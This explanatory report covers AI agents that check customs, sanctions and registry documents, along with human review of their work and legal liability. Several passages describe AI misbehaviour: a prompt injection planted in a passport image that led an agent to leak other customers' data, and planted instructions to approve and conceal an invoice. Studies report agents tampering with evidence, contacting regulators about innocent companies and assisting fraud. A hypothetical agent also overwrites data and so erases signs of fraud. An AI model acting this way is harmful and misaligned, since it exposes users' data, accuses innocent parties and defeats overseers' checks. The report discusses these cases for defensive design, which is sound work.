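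An agent also needs a current copy of the Companies House register. By 31 March 2026, Companies House had removed 22,900 documents and 151,000 misused company addresses, and an agent using an old copy might still treat them as valid.

### How ownership chains defeat name matching

Suppose a sanctioned man owns 60% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 60% of the seller. His name is not on the invoice or among the seller's directors, so checking those names against the sanctions list finds no match.

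Under a US Treasury rule, a company counts as blocked if sanctioned parties own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Suppose a sanctioned man owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a seller. The holding company is blocked, so the seller is too. To find this, an agent has to trace the seller's ownership back to the man. Even then, it will wrongly clear the seller if it multiplies the two shares and gets 36%.

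The records for each step may also be incomplete. Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House* lists groups that the first British identity checks left for later, including companies that act as directors and the officers of companies that control others. Checks on the people who file documents for companies won't begin before November 2027, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*. A chain can therefore pass through people whose identity the registry hasn't checked.

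The same person can also appear under different details. Solicitors Journal's *Companies House and the architecture of financial crime* explains that directors have avoided being linked to their other companies by leaving out a middle name or changing an address or date of birth. Companies House now gives people who pass the identity check a personal code that connects their positions. The code should help the registry more than it helps an AI agent abroad that can search only by name.

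### Filings written for machine readers

Companies also write differently when they expect software to read their documents. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that automated downloads of the annual and quarterly reports American companies file for investors rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

Companies that expected more automated downloads made their reports easier for software to process. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected automated downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. Downloads by people had no meaningful connection to machine readability.

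This could mean that modern companies write tidier files, so the researchers also looked at a sudden change in how software assessed the text. In 2011, two finance scholars, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that sound negative in financial reports, and investors' software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words compared with companies that had few. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, and there was no such change in their use of words that only an older, general dictionary listed as negative. A similar pattern followed Google's 2018 release of BERT, an early language model.

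The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance and weaker in those at greater risk of being sued. Companies therefore seem to weigh the benefit of scoring well with the software against the risk of a lawsuit. Choosing gentler words is usually lawful, and the study didn't find that the companies lied. The study covered reports for investors, not registry entries or customs papers, so its figures shouldn't be applied to traders.

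The incentive does carry over. Traders usually can't see how a customs authority scores a shipment, but importers can buy some compliance software, and CBP works with one company whose software importers also use. If the authority and importers had the same checks, a dishonest importer could revise a false declaration until the software no longer flagged it. Honest importers would also test their declarations repeatedly to find mistakes, so an authority couldn't treat repeated testing as proof of fraud.

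Later work considers filings written with the help of language models. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made impressive claims about a company's technology so easy to produce that investors can no longer use them to tell real ability from invented. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites a similar concern about AI in company reports. An agent that treats a detailed, well-written company profile as a sign of a real business would have the same problem. No published study seems to have repeated Cao and colleagues' comparison with current language models reading customs or registry documents.

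### Does it matter whether AI made the document?

Generative AI makes it cheaper to produce a set of documents without the errors that exposed the car-parts shipment. There seem to be no official figures on how often traders use it for this, but there are numbers for other documents, such as expense receipts. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports that AppZen, a company that checks employees' expenses, detected no AI-generated fake receipts in March 2025, but that by mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8% of the fakes it found.

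AppZen says fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts, so the 70.8% is not the share of receipts that were fake. Its figures also cover only the fakes it caught, so part of the rise may come from better detection. The figures suggest that fraudsters switch tools quickly, but they are little help in estimating how common false invoices are in trade.

According to the *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026), software that looks for signs of image editing finds visual edits well but is "blind to semantic manipulations", which change a document's meaning. The pump invoice may contain no edits, because the seller typed the false price of $310 into its normal invoicing program.

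An honest exporter may also use AI to translate a product description or fill in a form. An agent that flagged every document with signs of AI would raise false alarms about such exporters and still miss the pump invoice. It makes more sense for the agent to check whether the important statements are true, whoever or whatever wrote them.

Electronic invoicing can make forgery by outsiders harder. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, quotes the view that sending invoices directly between companies' systems "essentially eradicates" the risk from AI-generated fakes. This is plausible when a stranger impersonates a supplier, but a real supplier can still send a false price through the system.

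### Checking facts against independent records

The best way to catch a consistent set of false papers is to check them against evidence that the trader didn't write and can't easily change. iAfrica's *Morocco's Customs AI Audits $65m in Imports, Recovers $5m in Undervaluation* reports that Moroccan customs officials found undervalued goods by comparing invoices with foreign customs data, market prices and companies' tax records. They recovered close to $5 million in duties, fines and related charges from audits of nearly $65 million in imports. The article relies on unnamed sources, doesn't separate the AI's contribution from that of the extra records or the officials, and gives no false alarm rate.

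The planned American "Detective Border" would use similar evidence. It would check production capacity and compare mirrored trade flows, according to Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* (2026). Mirrored flows are two countries' records of the same trade. If Vietnam exports more pumps to the United States than its factories can make, while its imports of Chinese pumps rise by a similar amount, transshipment becomes more likely. But totals can't show which pumps are Chinese, and lawful differences in timing, valuation and product codes also make two countries' records disagree.

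Checking several sources is better than checking one only if the sources are independent. Suppose each of three checks would expose half of all false origins. If their failures are independent, together they expose 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If the seller's website, its registry entry and a trade directory all repeat the seller's own statement, the second and third checks expose no more false origins than the first. An agent that counts such matching results as separate confirmations will be too confident.

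Registry checks can easily reveal a recently formed company or a shared address, but they can't confirm that a factory exists. An operator can ask the office named on a certificate of origin whether it issued the document. The operator should get the office's contact details from another source, because a forged certificate can include a false telephone number.

Physical inspection can reveal the wrong goods, the wrong quantity or a label stuck over "Made in China". It can't reveal the second payment for the pumps, and it may not reveal the origin of a product with no markings. Inspecting every shipment would also be too expensive.

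The agent can also record the source of each fact it extracts. For the pumps, its report would show that the price comes from the seller's invoice, and that the only evidence of Vietnamese origin is the seller's website and a certificate based on the seller's word. An officer could then see that nobody independent has confirmed either fact. Without the sources, the officer might read only that "all documents confirm Vietnamese origin".

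Ordinary software, not the model, should attach these sources, because a model can cite the wrong page or, as in the data attacks, mistake the seller's text for an official record. Even a correct citation proves only where a statement came from. Most honest shipments depend on facts that only the seller has stated, so holding every one would stop much of lawful trade. Operators could reserve the outside checks for cases where a false answer would matter most, such as an origin that greatly lowers the duty or a description that takes a pump off the export-control list.

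## What happens when the agent can act, and does human review catch its errors?

An agent that can clear goods or file declarations may act on a mistake within seconds, which leaves people less time to notice it before it does harm than if the agent only summarised documents. Operators usually count on people to catch such errors, but reviewers in the experiments below missed many of them, especially errors that looked plausible or took knowledge of the rules to spot. Nobody seems to have published an experiment with customs officers, so this evidence comes from office work, programming, medicine and benefit fraud.

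### What an agent may do

The table ranks seven permissions, roughly from the least harmful error to the most harmful.

| Permission | What one error does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a file | An officer works from a false or missing fact | Yes, if someone opens the documents before acting |
| Recommend a decision | A reviewer may adopt a wrong judgement | Yes, until someone acts on it |
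| Hold a shipment | Lawful goods wait, and the importer pays for storage | Partly: customs can release the goods, but not restore spoiled food or lost orders |
| Clear a shipment | Unlawful goods go through | Rarely: customs may collect unpaid duty later, but exported goods are hard to get back |
| Correct a declaration | A wrong value replaces a right one, or a tidy file hides a fraud | Only if the software kept the original |
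| File a declaration | The importer makes a false formal statement to the government | Partly: the importer can usually amend it, but may already face a penalty |
| Report a party to an authority | Officials may treat an innocent company as a suspect | Hardly: a retraction doesn't reach everyone who heard the accusation |

Which errors are worst depends on the goods. Wrongly clearing pumps for a chemical weapons plant is far worse than wrongly filing a declaration for socks. Importers complain about wrong holds but not about wrong clearances, so an operator that judged its agent by complaints would worry too much about holds and too little about clearances.

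Reversing a decision in the computer doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of failure, in which restoring a system to an earlier state doesn't repair the consequences outside it. Customs software can change the status of a shipment of pumps from "cleared" back to "held" in a second, but the pumps may already be on a truck.

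### Corrections that erase evidence

An agent that is allowed to both correct and file documents can turn a small reading error into a false declaration. Suppose it misreads the pump price as $810, as in the earlier example. Instead of reporting that the invoice no longer adds up, it may treat the total as the mistake, change it from $74,400 to $194,400 and file the declaration. At the invented duty rate of 10%, the Ohio company would pay $19,440 instead of $7,440. The change would also remove the mismatch that could have exposed the error.

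The same habit can help a smuggler. Suppose every document gives Vietnam as the origin of the pumps, except for one line of the packing list that gives China. An agent trained to tidy up data may treat "China" as a typing error and replace it. The officer then has no reason to ask about the origin, because the agent has removed the only visible sign of fraud.

Corrections can also hide a pattern. An unexpected country on one packing list is probably a mistake, but the same country on ten packing lists from one seller suggests that the goods really come from there. If the agent corrects each list as it arrives, nobody will notice that the same country keeps appearing.

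Brokers correct honest mistakes every day, so forbidding corrections would be impractical. Instead, the agent can propose a change and ask the importer to explain the conflict. Ordinary software can keep the original document and record who approved the new value. If the agent can delete or overwrite the original, the reliability of the record depends on the agent.

### A passport that misdirected an agent

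Broad permissions also let an attacker do more through the agent. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, researchers at TrendAI, which sells security products, built a test version of a system that banks use to check customers' identity. A customer uploads a passport image, software extracts the text, and an agent copies fields such as the name and document number into a database.

Text planted in a passport image led the agent to look up other customers' passport details and copy them into the attacker's record. The attacker could then read them on the page where customers confirm their data. The database's access controls did not block this because the agent used only tools it had permission to use.

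TrendAI tried 200 planted texts on each of 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. For most of the major vendors, at least one model leaked some data in response to at least one text. This is much weaker than a finding that most attacks succeeded, and the company has an interest in making the threat look serious. TrendAI also built the system it tested, so the results don't show that any real bank is vulnerable.

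The cause that TrendAI identifies is still convincing. The customer could see only one record, while the agent working on the customer's document could read and change them all. A monitoring agent with similar access to a broker's database could reveal one importer's prices to another, or alter a file unrelated to the document it is reading. Ordinary code can prevent this by limiting the agent to the file under review, though the planted text could still mislead the agent about that file.

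### Do agents report people without being asked?

Some language-model agents have contacted outsiders about suspected wrongdoing when their only task was to process documents. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) asked agents to summarise and log confidential company files. The agents also had tools for sending emails and for exporting, changing or deleting files. In 64 scenarios the files revealed serious violations, and in 64 matching ones they didn't. Each of twelve models ran five times on every scenario.

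| Behaviour, averaged over all models | Files with wrongdoing | Innocent files |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted an outsider, such as a regulator or journalist | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Tampered with evidence | 32.2% | 9.9% |

The models clearly reacted to the content of the files, but 2.8% is a high rate of outside contact when most companies are innocent. Suppose an agent with these rates reads 10,000 files, 1% of which show real wrongdoing. It would contact outsiders about 13 of the 100 guilty companies and 277 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so about 96% of these contacts would be about innocent companies.

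This probably overstates the number of false accusations. Keluskar and colleagues checked each email's recipients but not its contents, so some emails about innocent companies may have accused nobody. The models also differed widely. Across both kinds of file, GPT-5-mini contacted outsiders in 0.3% of runs, while Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, did so in 26.4%. Four of the twelve models were versions with their safety training removed. The study gives two different overall misbehaviour rates for one model, so the decimal places in its figures are unreliable.

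In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), agents in simulated companies sometimes tried to report conduct that the documents explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The documents mentioned keeping the water "under wraps", and the agents may have responded to the suspicious tone. Trade files often contain secretive language for lawful reasons, such as a buyer's wish to keep its supplier's name from competitors.

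Anthropic deliberately gave these agents powerful tools and told them to act on their own. Agents that expected to report to a human user usually took their concerns to that user instead of going outside the company. They were also less likely to go outside the company when its leaders didn't seem to be involved. Anthropic considers outside reporting generally inappropriate for current systems because they often see only part of the situation and misunderstand it.

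The subject is still relevant to newer models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which frontier models mislabelled data, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers. These are case studies, so they don't show how often a monitoring agent would do the same.

An operator can prevent most unprompted reports by giving the agent no way to contact outsiders. The agent can instead write up the suspected violation for a compliance officer, who knows the customer and can ask questions before anyone makes an accusation. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes liability for a machine's wrongful report as still unsettled.

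### The workload

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work.

The earlier example with one million declarations produced 58,500 alerts. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 9,750 hours:

58,500 × 10 ÷ 60 = 9,750

That would take five to six full-time officers a year, assuming each works about 1,800 hours. They would spend 8,250 hours reviewing lawful shipments. If ten minutes per alert were enough, an authority could easily afford these officers to catch 9,000 violations. But if it assigned only two, they would have less than four minutes per alert, and a legal right to human review would be of little use to the trader.

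An officer may be able to compare two numbers in ten minutes, but not find out whether a factory exists. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank-fraud system that sent 302 alerts a month to three full-time analysts, who had about 1.6 hours for each alert if they did nothing else. At that pace, reviewing the 58,500 customs alerts would take about 93,000 hours and require more than 50 full-time officers.

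The analysts said explanations written by a language model made the alerts easier to assess. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%. That figure covers only one month and seems to depend on the analysts' own verdicts, so it would also rise if the explanations persuaded them to confirm weak alerts.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The amount of review depends on whether the system sends its doubtful cases to people, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

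Officers who read only the alerts will never see the 1,000 violations that the agent clears in the example, however much time they have. Their review can remove false alarms, but it can't raise recall and can lower it. If they wrongly dismiss 10% of the 9,000 real violations the agent flagged, recall falls from 90% to 81%.

The agent also decides what to tell the reviewer about a flagged file. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated office tasks, including checking an invoice that needed further review. Some of the source pages contained instructions for another AI to do something harmful, such as approve the invoice and conceal it. The agents rarely followed these instructions, but in the 128 sessions where the instructions were in plain text, the agents told their user about them in only 36. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave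 29 of those warnings.

After the researchers added one sentence asking to be told about messages addressed to other AI agents, users learned of the harmful ones in 127 of 128 sessions. That number fell to 70 when the messages were written in a simple letter-substitution code. Operators should add such a sentence.

### How well do people check an AI's work?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like document review. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had chosen the values themselves so they could plant errors like those that language models had made on the same kind of table.

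| Planted error | How often reviewers caught it | A similar error in a trade file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | A price of $810 instead of $310 |
| A real number from the wrong row or column | About 77% | Gross weight entered as net weight |
| A value that broke the written rules | 31% | An HS code that a legal note excludes |

The reviewers had the rules on the screen, so their problem was applying them. Each kind of error may have appeared in only one or two tables, so the exact percentages could partly reflect how hard those tables were. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, an unusually high share. People who see one error in a hundred files may well pay less attention.

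Reviewers who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than other reviewers. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was about the same. A customs system that requires a long form to overrule the agent but one click to agree would probably push officers towards agreeing. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

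Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. It includes acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience corrects this bias. Participants answered 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. Some advisers had a record of always being right and others of always being wrong.

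When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, advisers with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and advisers with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that a good record made no difference. Many customs reviewers get no such feedback. Officers find out whether the agent was right about a crate's contents if they have it opened, but usually not if they approve the clearance on paper.

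The questions in that experiment were so hard that most people were close to guessing, but programmers checking familiar work also missed errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and still felt confident. They tended to run general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. In the pump example, a reviewer might confirm that the totals match without checking for a fluoropolymer lining.

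A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Do experts defer less?

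Specialists seem to defer to AI less than online workers do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with an AI's help. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. In 29, they corrected a mistake after good advice. The 560 include cases where the AI agreed with the expert, so the experts must have given in to a larger share of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Under time pressure, they didn't give in more often, but their errors were larger.

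*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. Many of the studies that did find the bias used online workers with no stake in the result. Beck and colleagues' figures may therefore be too pessimistic for experienced customs officers, though perhaps not for temporary staff clearing a backlog.

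People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In customs, false alarms could easily encourage this. At 15% precision, only about one flag in seven is correct, so an officer who has dismissed five wrong flags in a row may dismiss the sixth even if it marks a real violation.

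### Michigan's false fraud findings

MiDAS, Michigan's computer system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, shows how much harm automatic decisions can do before anyone corrects them. The system, which was not a language model, compared the records of employers and claimants. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it made most of its fraud accusations without any human review.

According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the system sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that people may have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. It then sent a letter charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

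The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early, partial review. Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases by then. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
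|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% should therefore be compared with 85%, not 93%. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the two groups could also have differed from the start. Either way, the agency later reversed nearly half of the findings that went to an investigator.

An earlier progress report from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. In 72% of the reversed cases that had involved staff, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator who applied the same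 method would reach the same wrong answer. A customs officer who misreads a tariff note the same way the agent does would likewise confirm its errors.

The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received too much money but hadn't intended fraud. Similarly, an AI agent that correctly finds a wrong HS code on a customs document can't tell from the code alone whether the importer lied.

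Appeals caught few of these errors. Claimants had appealed only 4,955 cases, while the agency reviewed 62,784 because nobody had appealed them. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes a further $20 million settlement that came after nearly nine years. An authority that relies on traders to contest wrong decisions should expect that many traders will not do so.

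### Reviews that catch more errors

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Customs could use this for blind second readings:

1. Software picks a random sample of files and removes the agent's findings.
2. An officer reads each file and records a decision.
3. Software compares that decision with the agent's, and another officer settles any disagreement.

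The sample has to include cleared files as well as flagged ones. Otherwise the officer would know that the agent had flagged every file, even with its findings removed. The cleared files also provide the random check of clearances described earlier. Reading 2,000 files for ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, adding only 3.4% to the 9,750 hours for the alerts. This review can't expose a mistake that the agent and both officers share, as the wage averaging in Michigan shows.

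Linking each claim to its source can make ordinary reviews faster and more accurate. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For example, a paragraph saying that the pumps "appear suitable for general industrial use" is hard to check unless it links to the line of the packing list that describes the lining, which a reviewer can read in seconds. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar approach for money-laundering alerts, in which each recommendation comes with cited evidence and a statement of what missing evidence would change it.

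Links can't reveal a page the agent never received, so reviewers still need the software's record of pages and searches. It may also help if the agent gives its best case for holding the pumps next to its best case for clearing them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong.

Operators can measure how many errors their reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the files awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers find at their normal pace. If they found 150 of 200, the operator could estimate their catch rate for those kinds of error at 75%, give or take about six points. The paper also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and suggests automating low-risk decisions that are easy to reverse, so that people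 have time for the rest. If reviewers miss too many of the planted errors, the operator can hire more reviewers, give each one fewer files, or withdraw the agent's permission to clear shipments.

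## Who is legally responsible when the agent is wrong?

The company that used the agent is usually responsible, even if it bought the software from someone else. Under US customs law, an importer whose agent makes a mistake owes any unpaid duty, but it owes a penalty only if it was careless or dishonest. Under US sanctions law, even a careful exporter can face a civil penalty. The software vendor's liability depends mostly on its contract and may be far less than the loss.

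### One sanctioned buyer, six companies

Suppose the Ohio company sells 50 pumps to a trading firm in Dubai for $20,000. A sanctioned man owns 60% of the firm, so US law treats the firm as blocked too. The Ohio company rents its monitoring agent from a software vendor, and the agent runs on a language model made by another company. The agent searches the sanctions list for the firm's name, finds no match and clears the sale.

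| Company | Its part in the sale | Why it might have to answer for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Sold the pumps | It dealt with a blocked company |
| Broker or freight forwarder | Prepared the export papers | It provided a service for a forbidden sale |
| Carrier | Shipped the pumps | It delivered goods to a blocked company |
| Bank | Processed the payment | It handled a blocked company's money |
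| Software vendor | Supplied the agent | It may have broken its contract with the exporter |
| Model developer | Supplied the language model | It may have broken its contract with the vendor |

If the first four are American, each may have committed its own violation, and none can excuse it by blaming the exporter's software. The vendor and the developer never dealt with the buyer, but they could still be liable because US law also forbids causing someone else's sanctions violation. The companies that traded with the buyer are much more obvious targets.

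### Liability without carelessness

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces most American sanctions. Civil liability is strict, which means OFAC can penalise a company that didn't know, and had no reason to know, that its buyer was blocked. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

Good controls still affect the size of the penalty. If the Ohio company reported the sale itself and OFAC didn't consider the case egregious, the base penalty under OFAC's guidelines would be half the value of the sale, or $10,000. If the case were egregious and the company hadn't reported it, the base penalty would be the legal maximum, which was $377,700 in 2025 for a sale of this size. OFAC then adjusts the base penalty for factors such as the quality of the company's compliance programme. It can also close a case with only a warning, but the sale is still a violation.

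Companies have already paid for errors in automated screening. In 2019, Apple paid about $467,000 to settle a case in which its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. In 2020, Amazon paid about $135,000, partly because its software missed an address in "Krimea", a variant spelling of Crimea. Both cases involved conventional software. A language model would probably have recognised both variations, but a company whose model missed something else would be in the same legal position.

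### Does relying on software count as reasonable care?

Customs law gives a careful importer more protection. The U.S. Code's *Entry of merchandise* requires the importer of record, the party legally responsible for an import, to use "reasonable care" when declaring goods, whether directly or through an authorised agent such as a broker. According to an article on Mondaq, no customs statute or regulation defines the term unequivocally.

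The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for the Imposition and Mitigation of Penalties* (2012) compare the importer's conduct with what one would expect of "a person in the same circumstances". Their examples of carelessness include classifying snow skis as water skis and ignoring a binding customs ruling, both mistakes that a language model can make.

The closest guidance on software is *Golden Ship*, a 2001 decision about relying on other people. The court held that an importer who relies on the exporter and the broker must still exercise reasonable care. The Trade Fraud Task Force's *A Resource Guide to Trade Fraud Enforcement* (2026), a joint publication of the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, cites the decision and states that an importer can't "contract away" its responsibility for a truthful declaration. Since even relying on a licensed broker doesn't satisfy the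 duty of reasonable care, an importer is unlikely to satisfy it by relying on an unlicensed program.

Relying on a single source can also be careless. For some textile imports involving a person the government has publicly named, the U.S. Code doesn't allow an importer to rely on that person alone for evidence of origin. The provision doesn't apply to pumps, but the same reasoning would count against an agent that confirmed the pumps' Vietnamese origin only from the seller's invoice and website. CBP also asks for more checks than before. Foley & Lardner's *The New CBP Supply Chain Integrity Guidelines* (2026) describes guidance under which too little investigation of forced labour in a supply chain may itself be a failure of reasonable care.

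Using an agent can still be part of taking care. Suppose two importers' agents choose the same wrong HS code. If one importer tested its agent on 500 past declarations and sends doubtful products to a licensed broker, it has a reasonable defence against a penalty. The other has almost no defence if it files whatever its agent suggests, despite published tests showing how often such codes are wrong.

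Either importer can still face penalties after the goods clear the port. The Task Force explains that CBP bases a release on an initial review of the importer's own information, and can audit the entry and penalise errors later.

### What a customs error can cost

Section 1592 of the U.S. Code's customs title sets maximum penalties for three levels of fault. Suppose the seller relabelled Chinese pumps as Vietnamese, and the importer's AI agent accepted the false origin. At the invented duty rates used earlier, the importer paid 10% duty on $74,400 instead of 35%, so the government lost $18,600. Suppose also that the pumps would sell for $110,000 in the United States, which is roughly what the law calls their domestic value.

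| Level of fault | Legal maximum | Usual range in the 2012 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence: the importer failed to use reasonable care | $37,200 (twice the lost duty) | $9,300–37,200 |
| Gross negligence: it knew or wantonly disregarded the facts, and was indifferent to its duties | $74,400 (four times the lost duty) | $46,500–74,400 |
| Fraud: it knowingly made a material false statement | $110,000 (the domestic value) | $93,000–110,000 |

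The importer must also pay the missing $18,600. If a violation doesn't affect the duty, the maximum penalty is 20% of the goods' dutiable value for negligence and 40% for gross negligence.

Records are very important because of who bears the burden of proof. If a negligence case goes to court, the government has to prove only that the false statement occurred, and the importer then has to prove that it wasn't negligent. For gross negligence, the government must prove every element, and for fraud, it must do so with clear and convincing evidence.

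An importer can avoid most of the penalty for a negligent or grossly negligent violation if it discloses the violation before it learns of a formal investigation and pays the missing duty. The penalty is then at most the interest on that duty. At an assumed 7% for one year, that would be about $1,300 instead of up to $37,200. Importers therefore have a financial reason to recheck a sample of the declarations their agents have prepared.

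These penalties may soon become harsher. The White House's *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026), an executive order from June, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to take steps towards making importers pay at least half the assessed penalty, with no reductions for repeat offenders. Under that minimum, an importer assessed the full $37,200 for negligence would owe at least $18,600. Morrison Foerster's *New Executive Order Signals Broad Customs Enforcement Overhaul* (2026) notes that the order doesn't change the legal standards by itself.

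A company that ignores an agent's known faults can also face a case under the False Claims Act, which covers companies that knowingly avoid paying money they owe the government. The Task Force explains that "knowingly" includes reckless disregard. The government can claim three times its loss, which would be $55,800 for the pumps, plus penalties. An employee who saw managers ignore repeated warnings about the agent could bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

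### When software repeats a mistake

Section 1592 makes an exception for clerical errors and mistakes of fact, unless they are part of a pattern of negligence. If an electronic system unintentionally repeats "an initial clerical error", the statute doesn't treat the repetition alone as such a pattern. An importer may therefore avoid a penalty if an employee types a wrong price into a database and the software copies it into 200 declarations.

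The exception fits language-model agents less well. The guidelines define a clerical error as a mistake in arithmetic or transcription. Misreading $810 as $310 could qualify, but choosing the code for pump parts when the invoice clearly describes complete pumps probably wouldn't, because that is an error of judgement. A mistake of fact doesn't excuse the importer either if it came from careless checking.

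It is also unclear whether the agent would be repeating one initial error. A model that misreads 200 invoices makes a new mistake each time, but an importer could argue that one flaw in the model caused them all. CBP could reply that nobody noticed 200 mistakes, and the guidelines treat errors across many entries as possible evidence of negligence. The exception becomes much weaker once CBP has told the importer about the error, because failing to correct it after that could be a violation.

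### What brokers have to do about a warning

A broker may generally rely on what its client tells it. But according to the Task Force, a broker that knows, suspects or has reason to know that the client has made an error must tell the client, advise on how to correct the error and keep a record of that communication.

A monitoring agent can therefore increase a broker's responsibilities. Suppose the agent flags one line of the packing list that gives China as the origin, but nobody opens the alert. CBP could argue that the broker had reason to know. That argument would be harder to make if the broker had no agent and had missed the line. But brokers who check less to avoid this problem risk breaching their duty of due diligence, and the June order calls for maximum penalties for brokers who neglect that duty.

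Under the 2012 guidelines, brokers face the penalties in the table only if they commit fraud or gain more than their normal fee from a careless violation. For other careless violations, CBP can fine brokers or suspend or revoke their licences under the separate law on brokers.

### The ruling on unlicensed software

In the United States, only a licensed broker may be paid to conduct "customs business" for an importer. In ruling H350722, dated 16 January 2026, CBP applied this rule to an unlicensed foreign company that ran an online platform for importers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms* describes the company's services and CBP's decision on each.

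| Service | Is it customs business? | CBP's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting importers with brokers | No | The platform doesn't decide what information the broker receives |
| Extracting data from shipping documents and filling in entry forms | Yes | The law covers preparing any part of a document meant for CBP |
| Suggesting HS codes of up to six digits | No | This is general information, not tied to an actual import |
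| Suggesting eight or ten digits to customers who use a broker through the platform | Yes | The longer codes direct how to prepare the entry |
| Submitting the form that registers an importer | Yes | The form supports the import declaration |

The decision about data extraction matters most for agents that prepare filings. A shipping file contains many names, dates and numbers, and someone has to choose which belong on the declaration. Diaz quotes CBP's view that an unlicensed company "cannot decide what data should appear on an entry", whether it extracts the data by hand or with software. Renting the extraction tool from another unlicensed company wouldn't have helped the platform. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, adds that the work counts as customs business even if nobody files the entry.

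The lawyers describe the limit on HS codes differently. Diaz presents six digits as the general limit for unlicensed companies. Finn thinks a tool that provides more digits may be lawful if it gives only general guidance, carries a meaningful disclaimer and operates separately from any broker service. A vendor can avoid the dispute by stopping at six digits, but its customers must then find the remaining digits elsewhere.

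Diaz's conclusion that AI can't replace American brokers holds for unlicensed companies working for importers, but the ruling doesn't stop a licensed broker from automating its own work. Importers may also file their own declarations, so the Ohio company could use an agent to prepare them.

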